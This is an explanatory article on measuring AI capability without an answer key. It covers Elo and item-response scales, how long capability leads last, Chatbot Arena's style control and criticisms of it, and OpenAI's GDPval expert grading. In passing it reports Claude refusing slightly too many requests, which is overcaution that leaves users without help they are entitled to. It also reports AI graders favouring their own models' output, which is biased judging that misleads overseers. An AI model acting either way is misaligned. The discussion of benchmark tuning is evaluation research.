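# Measuring general AI capability without ground truth, and how long capability leads last

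## What it means to measure capability without an answer key

General capability is an AI model's assumed overall ability across many kinds of task. The models are mostly large language models, programs that learn from vast amounts of text and can then write, reason and program on request. Researchers infer general capability from performance, since nobody observes it directly. They may run models through a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule), ask people which of two answers is better, or have one model grade another. They then turn the results into a score or a ranking. Buyers and policymakers use such rankings to judge which model is best and how far one company or country is ahead of the rest.

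Ground truth is an independently known value against which to check a measurement, such as a one-kilogram weight used to test a kitchen scale. AI capability has no such reference value, for two reasons that people often confuse. Individual questions may have no known answer, and even when every question has a known answer, there is no agreed standard for measuring general capability.

### Missing answers and a missing yardstick

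Much of what people ask of AI models has no answer key. Two competent editors may disagree about which of two cover letters is better. Even a puzzle that looks objective can lack a single right answer. Hernández-Orallo (2026), in *Artificiality's First Exam*, gives the letter series a, b, b, c, c. If the rule is "the nth letter n times", the next letter is c. If the rule is "one a, then each letter twice", it is d, and neither rule is much simpler than the other. Other questions have a definite answer that no one has found yet. Some of these can still be used for measurement because their answers are hard to find but easy to check. For example, an examiner who generates a series from a hidden rule knows the continuation without solving the puzzle.

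Now suppose every question does have a key. One model gets 90% of the mathematics questions right and 60% of the law questions, and another has the reverse. Which model is more capable overall depends on how much weight mathematics and law deserve, and answer keys don't provide those weights. Perrier (2025), in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence*, warns that a single ordering from less to more capable might not exist when systems excel at different tasks. Gregory Lewis has similarly argued that there is no good y-axis for plotting capability.

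This problem is particular to general-purpose systems. A program that detects a rare disease has a clear job, so its makers can choose a measure that suits it. Jo and Wilson (2026), in *Position*, use this contrast to argue that a benchmark score for a general-purpose model is an inference rather than a direct measurement, because anyone who treats the score as evidence has already assumed a theory of what being capable means. Averaging the share of correct answers, for example, assumes that every question counts equally.

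Solving one of these problems does not solve the other. Even with a perfect key for every question, we would still have to choose how to weight the skills. A website that collects votes on pairs of answers needs no key, because the votes are the data, but the mix of requests that voters happen to bring determines how much each skill counts.

### Rankings, intervals and ratios

The kind of number a measurement yields also matters. The psychologist Stanley Smith Stevens proposed the usual classification in 1946. The finishing order of a race is a ranking, or ordinal scale. It doesn't show whether the runner in second place lost by a step or by a lap. Degrees Celsius form an interval scale, on which a unit is the same size everywhere, so going from 10 to 20 degrees is as large a change as going from 20 to 30. But 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10, because zero is only the freezing point of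 water. In Fahrenheit, the same two temperatures are 68 and 50. Weight is a ratio scale because zero means no weight, so a four-kilogram bag is twice as heavy as a two-kilogram bag in any unit.

The scales differ in how much one can change their numbers without losing information. An ordinal scale, or ranking, allows any change that preserves the order. An interval scale allows only a shift of the zero and a change of unit, and a ratio scale allows only a change of unit. In Perrier's examples from AI, a place on a leaderboard is ordinal, while training time and energy use are ratio quantities. Perrier's example of an interval scale is a capability score, rightly described as "hypothetical".

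Percentages of correct answers form a ratio scale as counts of questions, but not as measures of capability. A model can score zero on a hard test and still have a good deal of ability. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025) note in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* that the early models GPT and GPT-2 would both score 0% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, although GPT-2 is much stronger. There is also no reason to think that going from 50% to 60% takes the same improvement as going from 85% to 95%.

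### Validity and saturation

Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. Lee Cronbach and Paul Meehl set out the idea in psychology in 1955, for traits such as personality that cannot be measured directly. Kearns (2026) writes in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how it does on a particular mathematics benchmark.

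Without ground truth, the evidence for validity has to be indirect. Scores should agree with other tests of the same property (convergent validity) and agree less with tests of other properties (discriminant validity). They should also predict performance outside the test. A mathematics test made of long, tangled stories would be suspect if it ranked models exactly as a reading test does. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) gives a subtler example, a benchmark that borrows problems from a school contest held without calculators. The numbers in those problems were chosen to make the arithmetic easy, so success on the benchmark would not predict success with larger numbers.

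Benchmark makers often haven't shown that their tests measure what they are meant to measure. Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. About 78% of the articles defined what they set out to measure, but nearly half of those definitions were contested. Only 53% gave evidence of construct validity. Only 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results, so readers of the others had little way to tell whether a narrow lead was due to chance.

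Even a valid test can become saturated, meaning that models score so close to its maximum that it no longer distinguishes between them. It becomes less informative well before scores reach 100%. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) applies the standard statistical treatment to language models. In this treatment, the information a question adds to an estimate of a model's ability is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of answering correctly. This product is largest at p = 0.5 and falls to about a twenty-fifth of that peak at p = 0.99. It also falls close to zero for questions that the model almost never gets right.

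When a test saturates, the leader has little room to improve its score while followers can still raise theirs, so the measured lead shrinks whether or not the difference in ability does. Replacing the test creates other problems, because questions from the new one leak into training data and developers can tune their models to well-known tests. Benchmark optimisation is training or tuning that raises scores on known tests more than it raises ability on new tasks.

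### Two formulas

Most attempts to get from observations to a scale rely on one of two closely related formulas. For pairwise comparisons the standard tool is the Bradley-Terry model, which gives every competitor one strength score. Ratings usually come in Elo points, after the chess master Arpad Elo. If A leads B by d points, then

chance that A beats B = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400))

A rating lead of 0 points gives an expected win rate of 50%, a lead of 20 gives 53%, 100 gives 64%, and 400 gives 91%, or odds of ten to one. Small leads are therefore hard to establish. Separating a true win rate of 53% from an even split by two standard errors takes roughly 1,200 direct comparisons.

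Statisticians use the formula to find the ratings that make the observed record of wins and losses most probable. They can recover only the differences between ratings, because adding 500 points to everyone's rating changes no prediction. The number 400 is also a convention. Arena, which runs the voting site Chatbot Arena, multiplies its fitted strengths by 400 and adds 1000 so that they resemble chess ratings, and describes the step as "purely cosmetic". A rating of 1300 therefore has meaning only within the pool of competitors used to calculate it.

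The model makes one prediction that data can refute. If A beats B 64% of the time and B beats C 64% of the time, A must beat C 76% of the time. Competitors that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors, cannot be ranked on a single line.

Item response theory treats questions somewhat as Bradley-Terry treats opponents. It is a family of models, developed for human examinations, that estimate the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the questions together. In a common version,

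chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

where θ (theta) is the test taker's ability, b is the difficulty of the question, and e is the constant 2.718. Plotted against ability, the chance of success traces an S-curve: flat near zero, steep in the middle, flat again near one. When ability equals difficulty the chance is 50%. The remaining number, a, is the question's discrimination, which sets how steep the curve is. With a = 1, an ability one unit above the difficulty gives 73% and two units give 88%; with a = 2, a single unit is enough for 88%. The simplest version, the Rasch model, holds a at 1 throughout.

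Jo and Wilson point out that when scoring takes discrimination into account, two models with the same share of correct answers can receive different ability scores if their errors fall on questions that discriminate differently. Ho and colleagues use whole benchmarks in place of single questions. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single scale of model capability maintained by the research organisation Epoch AI, is built the same way.

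The zero and unit of this scale are also arbitrary. Adding the same amount to all abilities and difficulties leaves every predicted score unchanged, as does halving them all and doubling every slope *a*. Researchers therefore have to choose the zero and unit themselves. Ho and colleagues did so by giving one older benchmark, WinoGrande, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), which estimates a capability scale in order to adjust AI prices for quality, also states that its origin and unit are arbitrary. Such scales need to be compared with care. *Messier* (2026), which fits a Rasch model to the results of AI agents, checks its scale against the ECI by rank order rather than absolute values, because the two draw on different benchmarks.

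Like the Celsius scale, a fitted ability scale has an arbitrary zero and unit, but researchers dispute whether its steps are equal, as Celsius degrees are. In *Introducing Flexible Monotone Multiple Choice Item Response Theory Models and Bit Scales*, Wallmark, Josefsson and Wiberg (2024) argue that distances on such a scale have no inherent meaning, because any rescaling that keeps the order gives an equally valid model once the curves are redrawn to match.

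Elo ratings can be rescaled in a way that changes the gaps between players but not the predictions. For example, replacing each rating r with 10^(r/400) turns ratings of 1000, 1100 and 1200 into strengths of 316, 562 and 1000. A player's chance of winning is then their share of the two players' combined strength. The second player still has a 64% chance of beating the first (562 out of 878), but the two equal steps of 100 have become steps of 246 and 438.

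Alongside this objection, Hernández-Orallo records the reply that statements about odds are meaningful. A step of 100 Elo points multiplies the odds of winning by about 1.8 anywhere on the scale. This is useful, but whether steps that are equal in odds are also equal in capability cannot be settled by any number of votes or test results. It seems safest to treat these as interval scales by convention, and to trust the order they give more than the distances.

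### Three ways to state a lead

A lead can mean a margin in score, the time a model spends at the top, or how many months other models trail behind. Epoch AI found that, since January 2026, the best open-weight models (those whose trained parameters anyone can download) had trailed the best closed models by an average of 8 ECI points, or four months.

Any doubt about the unit also applies to the margin. A margin of eight points means little to a reader without a comparison, such as Epoch AI's note that it is similar to the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, two OpenAI models. Time at the top is easy to count, from the day a model takes first place to the day it loses it, but it doesn't reflect the size of the margin. A model may hold first place for months by a difference well within the noise. Time at the top also depends on when rivals choose to release their models.

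A follower's lag in months is the time between the date the leaders reached a given level of capability and the date the follower did. Stretching the capability scale doesn't change either date, so the scale only needs to rank models correctly. This advantage is partly lost when analysts interpolate between releases or fit straight trend lines, because those methods depend on distances on the scale.

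There are two kinds of lag. The backward-looking lag is the time since the leaders first reached the follower's current level. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) calculates it by taking the follower's release date and subtracting the earliest date on which any closed model scored at least as high. The forward-looking lag is the time the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. The two lags are equal if both sides advance at the same steady pace, but they differ if the leaders speed up and the follower does not.

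In the following invented timeline, the leaders gain one point a month until month 12 and three points a month after that. The follower gains one point a month throughout.

| Month | Leaders' score | Follower's score | Margin | Backward-looking lag | Forward-looking lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 112 | 104 | 8 points | 8 months | 8 months |
| 20 | 136 | 112 | 24 points | 8 months | 24 months |
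| 26 | 154 | 118 | 36 points | 12 months | 36 months |

At month 20, the leaders have been moving at triple speed for eight months, but the backward-looking lag has not changed. The follower has only just reached 112, the level at which the leaders began to accelerate, so this lag still reflects only the leaders' progress before they sped up. The forward-looking lag has tripled, but it depends on the assumption that the follower will keep its current pace. If the follower also sped up to three points a month from month 20, it would cover the 24 points in eight months, and the two lags would again be equal.

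The time between a leader reaching some level and the follower reaching it is both kinds of lag, depending on the date from which we measure. The leaders reach 112 in month 12 and the follower reaches it in month 20, so eight months is both the forward-looking lag as of month 12 and the backward-looking lag as of month 20. We can calculate the backward-looking lag on the date it describes, but we can only forecast the forward-looking lag until the follower reaches that level.

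Backward-looking and forward-looking lags can differ by months for the same model, as estimates for Kimi K3 show. The Chinese company Moonshot announced this open-weight model in July 2026. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the pseudonymous analyst scaling01 (2026) placed it between two American models on the ECI, which gave a backward-looking lag of 4.4 to 5.3 months. This is a range because models are released at intervals, so a follower's score usually falls between those of two leading models, and the analyst must choose which one to count from. For the forward-looking lag, scaling01 extended the trend of Chinese models until it reached the estimated score of Claude Mythos Preview, which the American company Anthropic had announced in April. That gave a lag of 11 months from the April announcement, while Moonshot's own steeper trend gave about 8.6. The forward-looking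 figures are less certain because they depend on a straight trend line and on a score for Mythos Preview that scaling01 converted from Anthropic's own version of the index.

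## Chatbot Arena: votes by users, and the effect of style

A lag measured in months is only as reliable as the ranking used to calculate it, and the best-known ranking of AI models is based on votes by the public. Chatbot Arena began in 2023 as a project of LMSYS, a research group with roots at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena and is now called Arena. On 22 November 2026, its text leaderboard covered 427 models and used 9.2 million votes (Arena, 2026).

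### From a vote to a rating

A visitor types their own request, and the site picks two models and shows their answers side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor may continue the conversation, then votes for A, for B, for a tie or against both. The site reveals the models' names only after the vote, so visitors can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

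Arena then cleans the data. According to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026), it discards conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity (under 4% of votes), thins out prompts that many people repeat (about 10%), and removes voters whose choices look arbitrary. It fits a Bradley-Terry model to the remaining votes and gives less weight to common kinds of battle, so that heavily sampled models don't dominate the result. A new model needs at least 1,000 votes before it joins the list.

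Chatbot Arena uses votes instead of an answer key, so its rating measures how often users prefer one model's answers to another's on whatever requests they bring. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) notes that the data also depend on who chooses to visit the site and who chooses to vote. Arena heads its text leaderboard with the question "Which model is the best at everyday chat?", and everyday chat is much narrower than general capability.

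The fit also assumes that one number per model is enough to predict votes. *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (2026) tested this on Arena votes and found that the assumption fails when the two models are similar, as members of one model family often are. Circular results, where A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, matter less, because methods that allow for them predicted new votes hardly any better than ordinary methods.

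### Separating style from content

In the summer of 2024, GPT-4o mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, ranked near the top of the leaderboard, while Anthropic's Claude models ranked lower than many users expected. Interconnects' *GPT-4o-mini changed ChatBotArena* examined the battles between GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Sonnet and attributed the rankings to GPT-4o mini's distinctive style, full of lists and line breaks, and to Claude refusing slightly too many requests.

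That August, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, introduced style control. They kept the Bradley-Terry model and added four differences between the two answers: length, number of headings, number of bold passages and number of lists. With a single style feature the formula becomes

chance that A's answer wins = 1 / (1 + 10^(−(d + c·x)/400))

where d is A's rating lead, x is the difference in style and c is the number of points that one unit of x is worth. The analyst estimates the ratings and c together, choosing the values that make the recorded votes most probable.

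For length, x is the difference between the two answers' lengths divided by their sum, with length counted in tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). A gap of 20 tokens therefore counts as 0.02 between answers of 500 and 520 tokens, but as 0.33 between answers of 20 and 40 tokens.

An invented example shows how a lead can shrink. Model A usually writes 600 tokens and model B 400, so x is usually 0.2. In the ordinary ranking A leads by 30 points, an expected win rate of 54.3%. But lengths vary from one request to the next, so we can sort the battles by relative length:

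| A's answer and B's answer | x | A's win rate | Equivalent lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 and 600 tokens | −0.2 | 48.6% | −10 points |
| 500 and 500 tokens | 0 | 51.4% | 10 points |
| 600 and 400 tokens | 0.2 | 54.3% | 30 points |
| 700 and 300 tokens | 0.4 | 57.1% | 50 points |

Each increase of 0.2 in relative length goes with another 20 points, so c is 100. At equal length, A leads by only 10 points, which is the lead a style-controlled ranking would show.

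When Li and colleagues applied the method to the real votes, GPT-4o mini and xAI's Grok-2 mini dropped below most of the leading models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Meta's Llama 3.1 405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first place with the latest ChatGPT-4o, and Llama 3.1 405B rose to third. The length of a response mattered far more than its headings, bold text or lists.

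Arena now shows the style-controlled ranking by default. On 22 November 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led it with 1527 points, followed by Gemini 4 Argon (1520), Gemini 4 Neon and Meta's Muse Wonder (both 1512), and Claude Opus 5.5 (1507). The next table compares two slightly earlier Arena rankings from autumn 2026, one without style control and one with it. The zero of each scale is arbitrary, so only the ranks and the gaps between scores in the same column are meaningful.

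| Model | Without style control | With style control |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Argon | 1526 (1st) | 1522 (2nd) |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 1516 (2nd) | 1507 (4th) |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1513 (3rd) | 1502 (7th) |
| Muse Wonder | 1501 (7th) | 1511 (3rd) |
| GPT-4o mini | 1286 (265th) | 1318 (270th) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) | 1281 (273rd) | 1343 (234th) |

With style control, GPT-4o mini goes from 5 points ahead of Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 25 points behind. Each of these two old models has the same number of votes in both lists, so the change comes almost entirely from the adjustment. The lists date from different days, so new votes may explain part of any change among the newest models. Even so, the adjustment no longer always favours Anthropic. Claude Opus 5.5 is 15 points ahead of Muse Wonder without it and 4 points behind with it. OpenAI gains more from the adjustment. Its highest-ranked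 model with style control is 23rd, and the same model is 43rd without it.

### When a longer answer is a better one

Style control does not isolate content because, as Li and colleagues acknowledged, length and formatting are related to quality. A model that works through a reasoning problem step by step writes a longer answer and is also more likely to get it right.

Including each model's identity in the regression doesn't solve this, because a model's answers vary in quality. *The Value of Personalization in Large Language Model Responses* found that most of the variation in accuracy is within models rather than between them. If a model's longer answers also tend to be more accurate, the estimated effect of length will include some of the effect of accuracy. Suppose that, in the invented example, 15 of the 20 points attributed to length came from worked steps that made A's answers correct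 more often. A's real lead in content would then be 25 points, and the adjusted figure of 10 would be further from it than the original 30.

*What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) is the best recent test of how style affects votes. It analysed about 137,000 French-language votes on 116 models, cast on Compar:IA, a voting site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting alone moved Mistral Large from 3rd to 24th and GPT-5.3 from 45th to 27th. Adjusting for length, readability, vocabulary and sentence structure as well moved 36 of the 116 models by at least ten places.

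Two features remained clearly associated with winning throughout. An answer with one standard deviation more bold text had 11% higher odds of winning, equivalent to about 18 Elo points. The same increase in variety of vocabulary went with 17% higher odds, or about 27 points. Varied vocabulary may not be a matter of style, since an answer that covers more material will need more distinct words.

Zilinskas and colleagues then compared the rankings with outside benchmarks and found no evidence that the adjusted ones measured capability better. They recommend publishing both versions side by side. This seems right to me only because a lead in both rankings is safer to trust than a lead in one. There is no basis for treating either ranking as the true one.

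In August 2025 Arena noticed that style affected votes on search answers differently from votes on ordinary chat, and it returned its search leaderboard to the plain Bradley-Terry fit.

Tone, like length, is hard to separate from quality. LMArena had noticed that newer models were more emotionally expressive, so *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added the number of emoji and a five-step tone scale, from very negative to very positive, to its style controls. A friendly answer may win because it flatters the voter or because it is more helpful, and Arena accepts that its data can't rule out a link between positive tone and quality. On Compar:IA, each standard deviation increase in emoji use was associated with only about 3% higher odds of winning.

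### The Llama 4 Maverick episode

In April 2025 Meta released Llama 4 Maverick, an open-weight model. In its announcement, which the software developer Simon Willison reproduced, Meta advertised a score of 1417 on LMArena for "an experimental chat version". That version ranked second on the leaderboard, but it was not the model people could download.

Within days, LMArena said in a statement quoted by Willison (2025) that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for human preference". It published more than 2,000 of the variant's battles and added the downloadable model to the site. That model ranked 32nd, below older rivals such as GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to a user's post in Tech Edition's *Meta’s plain Maverick AI model falls behind in benchmark rankings*. By November 2026 it had fallen to 260th.

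Style control lowered the tuned variant only from second place to fifth, The Decoder reported. Places are a crude measure, but that drop is small compared with the thirty places between the tuned and downloadable versions. Either Meta's tuning had improved the substance of the answers, or voters were responding to qualities that counts of tokens, headings and bold passages don't capture. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which is based on benchmarks, Epoch AI ranked the downloadable model 15th of 101 models at its release.

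### Private testing and unequal data

Three weeks later, *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) made a broader criticism, based on 2 million battles involving 243 models from 42 providers. Several of the researchers worked at Cohere, which had its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclosed that. They found that some companies tested many unnamed variants on the site and published only the score of the one they chose. They counted 27 such variants from Meta and 10 from Google tested between January and March 2025.

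Choosing the best of several scores inflates the result even when the variants are identical, because the highest score was probably raised by chance. Singh and colleagues showed this by entering the same small model twice under different names. The copies scored 1069 and 1052, and four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1097 and 1059, with nine models between them.

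The size of the advantage is in dispute. Singh and colleagues simulated it but gave inconsistent figures, with about 100 points for 10 variants in one passage and about 50 points for 20 in another. Arena replied that the simulation used an arbitrary spread of scores. Arena estimated the advantage at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes each, shrinking towards zero as new votes arrive. It also noted that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error.

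A short calculation explains much of the disagreement. Arena's margin of error for a model with 3,000 to 4,000 votes is about ±10 points, which implies a standard error of about 5. The best of 50 identical variants will on average score 2.25 standard errors too high, or 11 points, which matches Arena's estimate. For the best of 10 variants to gain 100 points, their scores would need a standard deviation of about 65, far more than the 5 expected from chance, so the variants would have to differ in how much voters really like them.

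New votes remove the part of the advantage that comes from luck, but not the part that comes from choosing the variant voters like best. Arena considers this second part legitimate because it helps companies find their best models. That defence is sound if the variant voters like best is also the most capable, but the Maverick episode gives some reason to doubt this. Willison (2025), in *Understanding the recent criticism of the Chatbot Arena*, also noted that Arena's first reply didn't address the selective publication of scores.

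The second complaint was about unequal access to data. Companies receive the prompts that users send to their models, which show what voters ask for. Singh and colleagues estimated that OpenAI had received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models together had received 29.7%. On some days a single Google or OpenAI model took part in 34% of battles, while the maximum for the startup Reka was 3.3%. They also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of the 243 models, though it listed only 47 as retired.

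Arena objected that open models accounted for 40.9% of the battles, not the 8.8% it thought the critics were claiming. The two sides are closer than this suggests, because the critics' 8.9% covers only fully open-source models. Adding the 29.7% for open-weight models gives 38.6%. Arena also said that any company could test as many variants as its capacity allowed, and that it showed the best models more often to give users a better experience.

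Singh and colleagues tested whether the data help by training versions of a model with different shares of Arena data. Raising the share from zero to 70% increased the model's win rate on ArenaHard, a test built from Arena prompts, from 23.5% to 49.9%. Performance on other tasks improved little, as one would expect from benchmark optimisation. Arena countered that ArenaHard has only 500 prompts and uses an LLM judge instead of human voters. The experiment therefore doesn't show how many points a company would gain on the real leaderboard.

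Arena has since changed several rules. In September 2025 it began to mark the score of a privately tested model as preliminary until enough new votes arrive after release. Its current policy, *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, requires a company that wants a score listed before release to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also publishes a list of retired models. It says that it typically samples public models with equal probability, whereas LMArena's earlier *Leaderboard Policy* gave the top ten extra weight. But companies may still test several variants privately and withdraw them. Singh and colleagues had asked for a ban on withdrawing scores and a public limit on the number of variants, and Arena adopted neither.

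### What voters can detect

Most of these worries would matter less if voters could reliably recognise the better answer. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reported good agreement between the site's users and expert raters. *Search Arena* (2025), a later study of models that search the web, found lower agreement. Three experts judged 100 battles and agreed with the user 68% of the time when ties were left out, compared with the 50% expected by chance. With a sample of this size, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from about 59% to 77%.

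Disagreement of this kind shrinks the gaps between ratings. Suppose that experts prefer model A's answers 60% of the time, which corresponds to a 70-point lead, and that users agree with the experts in 68% of battles, whichever model the experts chose. Users will then prefer A only 53.6% of the time, and its lead will shrink to 25 points. A will still be ahead, though, and with enough votes the ratings will show it.

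Errors that lean in one direction are more serious than random ones, because collecting more votes makes the result more precise without correcting it. In *Style Over Substance*, Wu and Aji had crowd workers, experts and language models compare machine-generated answers containing deliberate flaws. The evaluators rated answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. Factual errors are harder to notice than grammatical mistakes because the reader has to know or check the facts.

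Voters can also be influenced by things unrelated to the answer. In 2026 Arena began turning some one-model conversations into battles partway through. Voters in these battles favoured the answer on the left, and models from the same company as the model they had been talking to. Arena corrected for both tendencies as it does for style, by adding a term to the regression.

The gaps at the top of the leaderboard are small enough for any of these effects to change the order. Arena gives each model a range of ranks that fits its margin of error. In autumn 2026, this range included first place for three models in the style-controlled list, two in the list without style control, and eight on hard English prompts, where there are fewer votes and the margins are wider. On 22 November, Gemini 4 Carbon led Gemini 4 Argon by 7 points, which corresponds to an expected win rate of 51%, and led the model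 in 15th place by 34 points, which corresponds to 55%.

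## GDPval: experts comparing professional work

Anyone can vote on Chatbot Arena, whether or not they know the subject. In September 2025 OpenAI released *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), a test that instead asks experienced professionals to compare work by AI models with work by people in the same occupation. It is named after gross domestic product (GDP) because OpenAI drew the tasks from the sectors that contribute most to GDP.

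The professionals judge finished work, such as a legal brief or a nursing care plan, so there is no answer key. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing company, shows one of the tasks in its *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. The technician for a touring band has to draw a one-page stage plan showing where five musicians and their microphones, amplifiers and monitors go, with numbered lists of inputs and outputs. Many different plans would work, some better than others.

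### Tasks from 44 occupations

OpenAI began with the nine sectors that each account for more than 5% of US GDP. Within each sector, it chose up to five occupations with the highest total wages among those where at least 60% of tasks were digital. GPT-4o classified the tasks as digital or not, and OpenAI weighted them by official ratings of their importance, frequency and relevance. The resulting 44 occupations, whose workers together earn about $3 trillion a year, include software developers, lawyers, registered nurses, film editors and concierges.

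Professionals with an average of 14 years' experience wrote the tasks from their own work and produced a deliverable for each one. Other experts reviewed each task an average of five times. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published results come from a public "gold" subset of 220, five for each occupation. The gold tasks take a professional nearly seven hours on average.

GDPval uses wages to choose occupations but not to weight them. Each occupation supplies five of the 220 tasks, so an overall win rate gives US concierges, who earn $1.8 billion a year in total, the same weight as software developers, who earn $239 billion. Equal weighting is as much a choice as any other weighting of skills.

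### How far the graders agree

Graders work in the occupation that the task comes from. They see the request, the reference files and the unlabelled deliverables, and decide whether the AI's version is better than, as good as, or worse than the human's. A comparison takes over an hour on average. Each model attempted every task three times and three graders judged each attempt, for a total of 1,980 comparisons per model. The blinding was imperfect because OpenAI's models often used em dashes and Grok sometimes referred to itself by name.

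Claude Opus 4.1 did best of the seven models, all of which are now old. Experts rated 47.6% of its deliverables as good as the human's or better. OpenAI's own models improved quickly, from a win rate of 12.5% for GPT-4o to 39.0% for GPT-5, released about 15 months later.

To measure agreement between graders, Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the grader preferred the model's work, 0 if the grader preferred the human's, and 0.5 for a tie. For two graders of the same deliverable,

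agreement = 1 − |first grader's score − second grader's score|

Opposite verdicts thus count as 0, and a tie against a preference counts as 0.5. Average agreement was 70.8%.

When the work is evenly matched, two graders choosing at random would agree about 50% of the time, but chance agreement is higher when one side usually wins. For example, two graders who each picked GPT-4o's work at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases, because both would usually pick the human's work. Agreement was highest for the weakest models, so the 71% average overstates agreement for the strongest models, which are the hardest to rank.

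As with Arena's voters, disagreement among graders narrows the measured gaps between models. If professionals share a standard and each grader independently applies it correctly with the same probability, 71% agreement implies that this probability is about 82%. A true difference of 10 points between two models' win rates would then be measured as 6.5 points. Real graders presumably make more mistakes when the work is close in quality, which would explain why GPT-4o's 12.5% is below the 18% that this calculation gives a model that was worse on every task.

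Hiring more graders reduces the random error but doesn't add tasks. If all 1,980 comparisons were independent, the margin of error around a 50% win rate would be about ±2 points. If the nine verdicts on each task always matched, the margin would be nearly ±7 points. The true margin lies in between, so a lead of two or three points is weak evidence of a real difference.

OpenAI also asked other experts to review GPT-5 deliverables that had lost their comparisons. In 23% of these ratings, the expert judged GPT-5's version better. Without ground truth, no one can tell how often someone made a mistake and how often two competent people wanted different things.

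Because expert grading is slow, OpenAI trained an automatic grader based on GPT-5. It agreed with the human graders 65.7% of the time. That is only five points below the humans' agreement with one another, but the grader's margin above 50% is about three quarters of theirs. Its agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, which fits other evidence that models favour their own output. OpenAI does not treat the grader as a full substitute for experts.

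### Presentation and substance

Graders explained their choices in writing, and OpenAI used a model to sort the explanations into types of failure. In a revised version of the paper, Patwardhan and colleagues give the results as shares of all samples. The table adds up their detailed categories.

| Reason for rejecting the model's work | Claude Opus 4.1 | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
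| Factual errors | 2.7% | 2.2% | 3.4% | 3.2% |
| Missing files, content or visuals, or the wrong file format | 8.5% | 10.0% | 23.4% | 22.6% |
| Broken formatting or unusable files | 3.5% | 5.9% | 6.0% | 9.0% |

Every model lost more often for failing to deliver what the task required than for bad formatting. These figures don't support the claim in the paper's first version that GPT-5 lost mainly because of formatting errors, though they do support the view that Claude's files looked better than GPT-5's.

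The table leaves many of Claude's losses unexplained, though. Claude lost about 52% of its comparisons, but the labelled failures cover only 15% of its samples. The low rate of factual errors also counts only errors that graders noticed and wrote down. Wu and Aji's experiment with flawed answers suggests that evaluators can miss such errors, although GDPval's graders had more time and expertise.

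The best evidence on formatting comes from an experiment with GPT-5. OpenAI wrote a general prompt telling the model to convert its files to images, look at them, and fix any text or graphics that were cut off, overlapping or hard to read. The prompt eliminated the stray black squares that had appeared in over half of GPT-5's PDFs, and it reduced the share of PowerPoint files with egregious formatting errors from 86% to 64%. The win rate against humans rose by 5 percentage points from 39%, a gain of about 36 Elo points.

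More reasoning effort raised GPT-5's win rate by up to 6.1 points, only slightly more than the 5 points gained alongside tidier files. Formatting may not account for all 5 points, because the prompt also told GPT-5 to check its work against the instructions and avoid unnecessary words. OpenAI also improved the software around the model and had a GPT-5 judge pick the best of four attempts. Better formatting could raise the win rate further, since most PowerPoint files still had serious faults.

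Results by file type are consistent with this. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude won 48% of comparisons on PowerPoint files and 46% on PDFs, but only 14% on plain text, where GPT-5 won 22%. So Claude's overall lead depended on formats where layout matters. Part of the difference may come from the tasks, since the plain text and slides came from different occupations.

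Arena's style control would be harder to justify for GDPval, because presentation is part of the quality of professional work. A client can't use a slide deck with half the text cut off. However, a page of formatting instructions can raise a model's win rate by several points, so as a measure of general capability, the win rate reflects how the developer has set the model up more than what the model can do.

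### GDPval-AA: models in place of the graders

An expert's first review of a deliverable took 109 minutes on average and cost about $86 at median wages. If every comparison took that long, grading one model would cost roughly $170,000. Artificial Analysis has adapted the test into GDPval-AA, which can rank new models soon after release.

Artificial Analysis describes the procedure in its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. Each model attempts the 220 public tasks with the same tools for running code, searching the web and viewing images, and has up to 250 turns to finish. A language model then compares two anonymous submissions from different models. The early version used a single judge, Gemini 3 Pro, according to *Independent AI testing authority turns from saturated knowledge benchmarks*. The current one draws each verdict from a panel of three: GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude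 Opus 5. Artificial Analysis converts the verdicts into Elo-type scores with a variant of the Bradley-Terry model that allows for unreliable judges.

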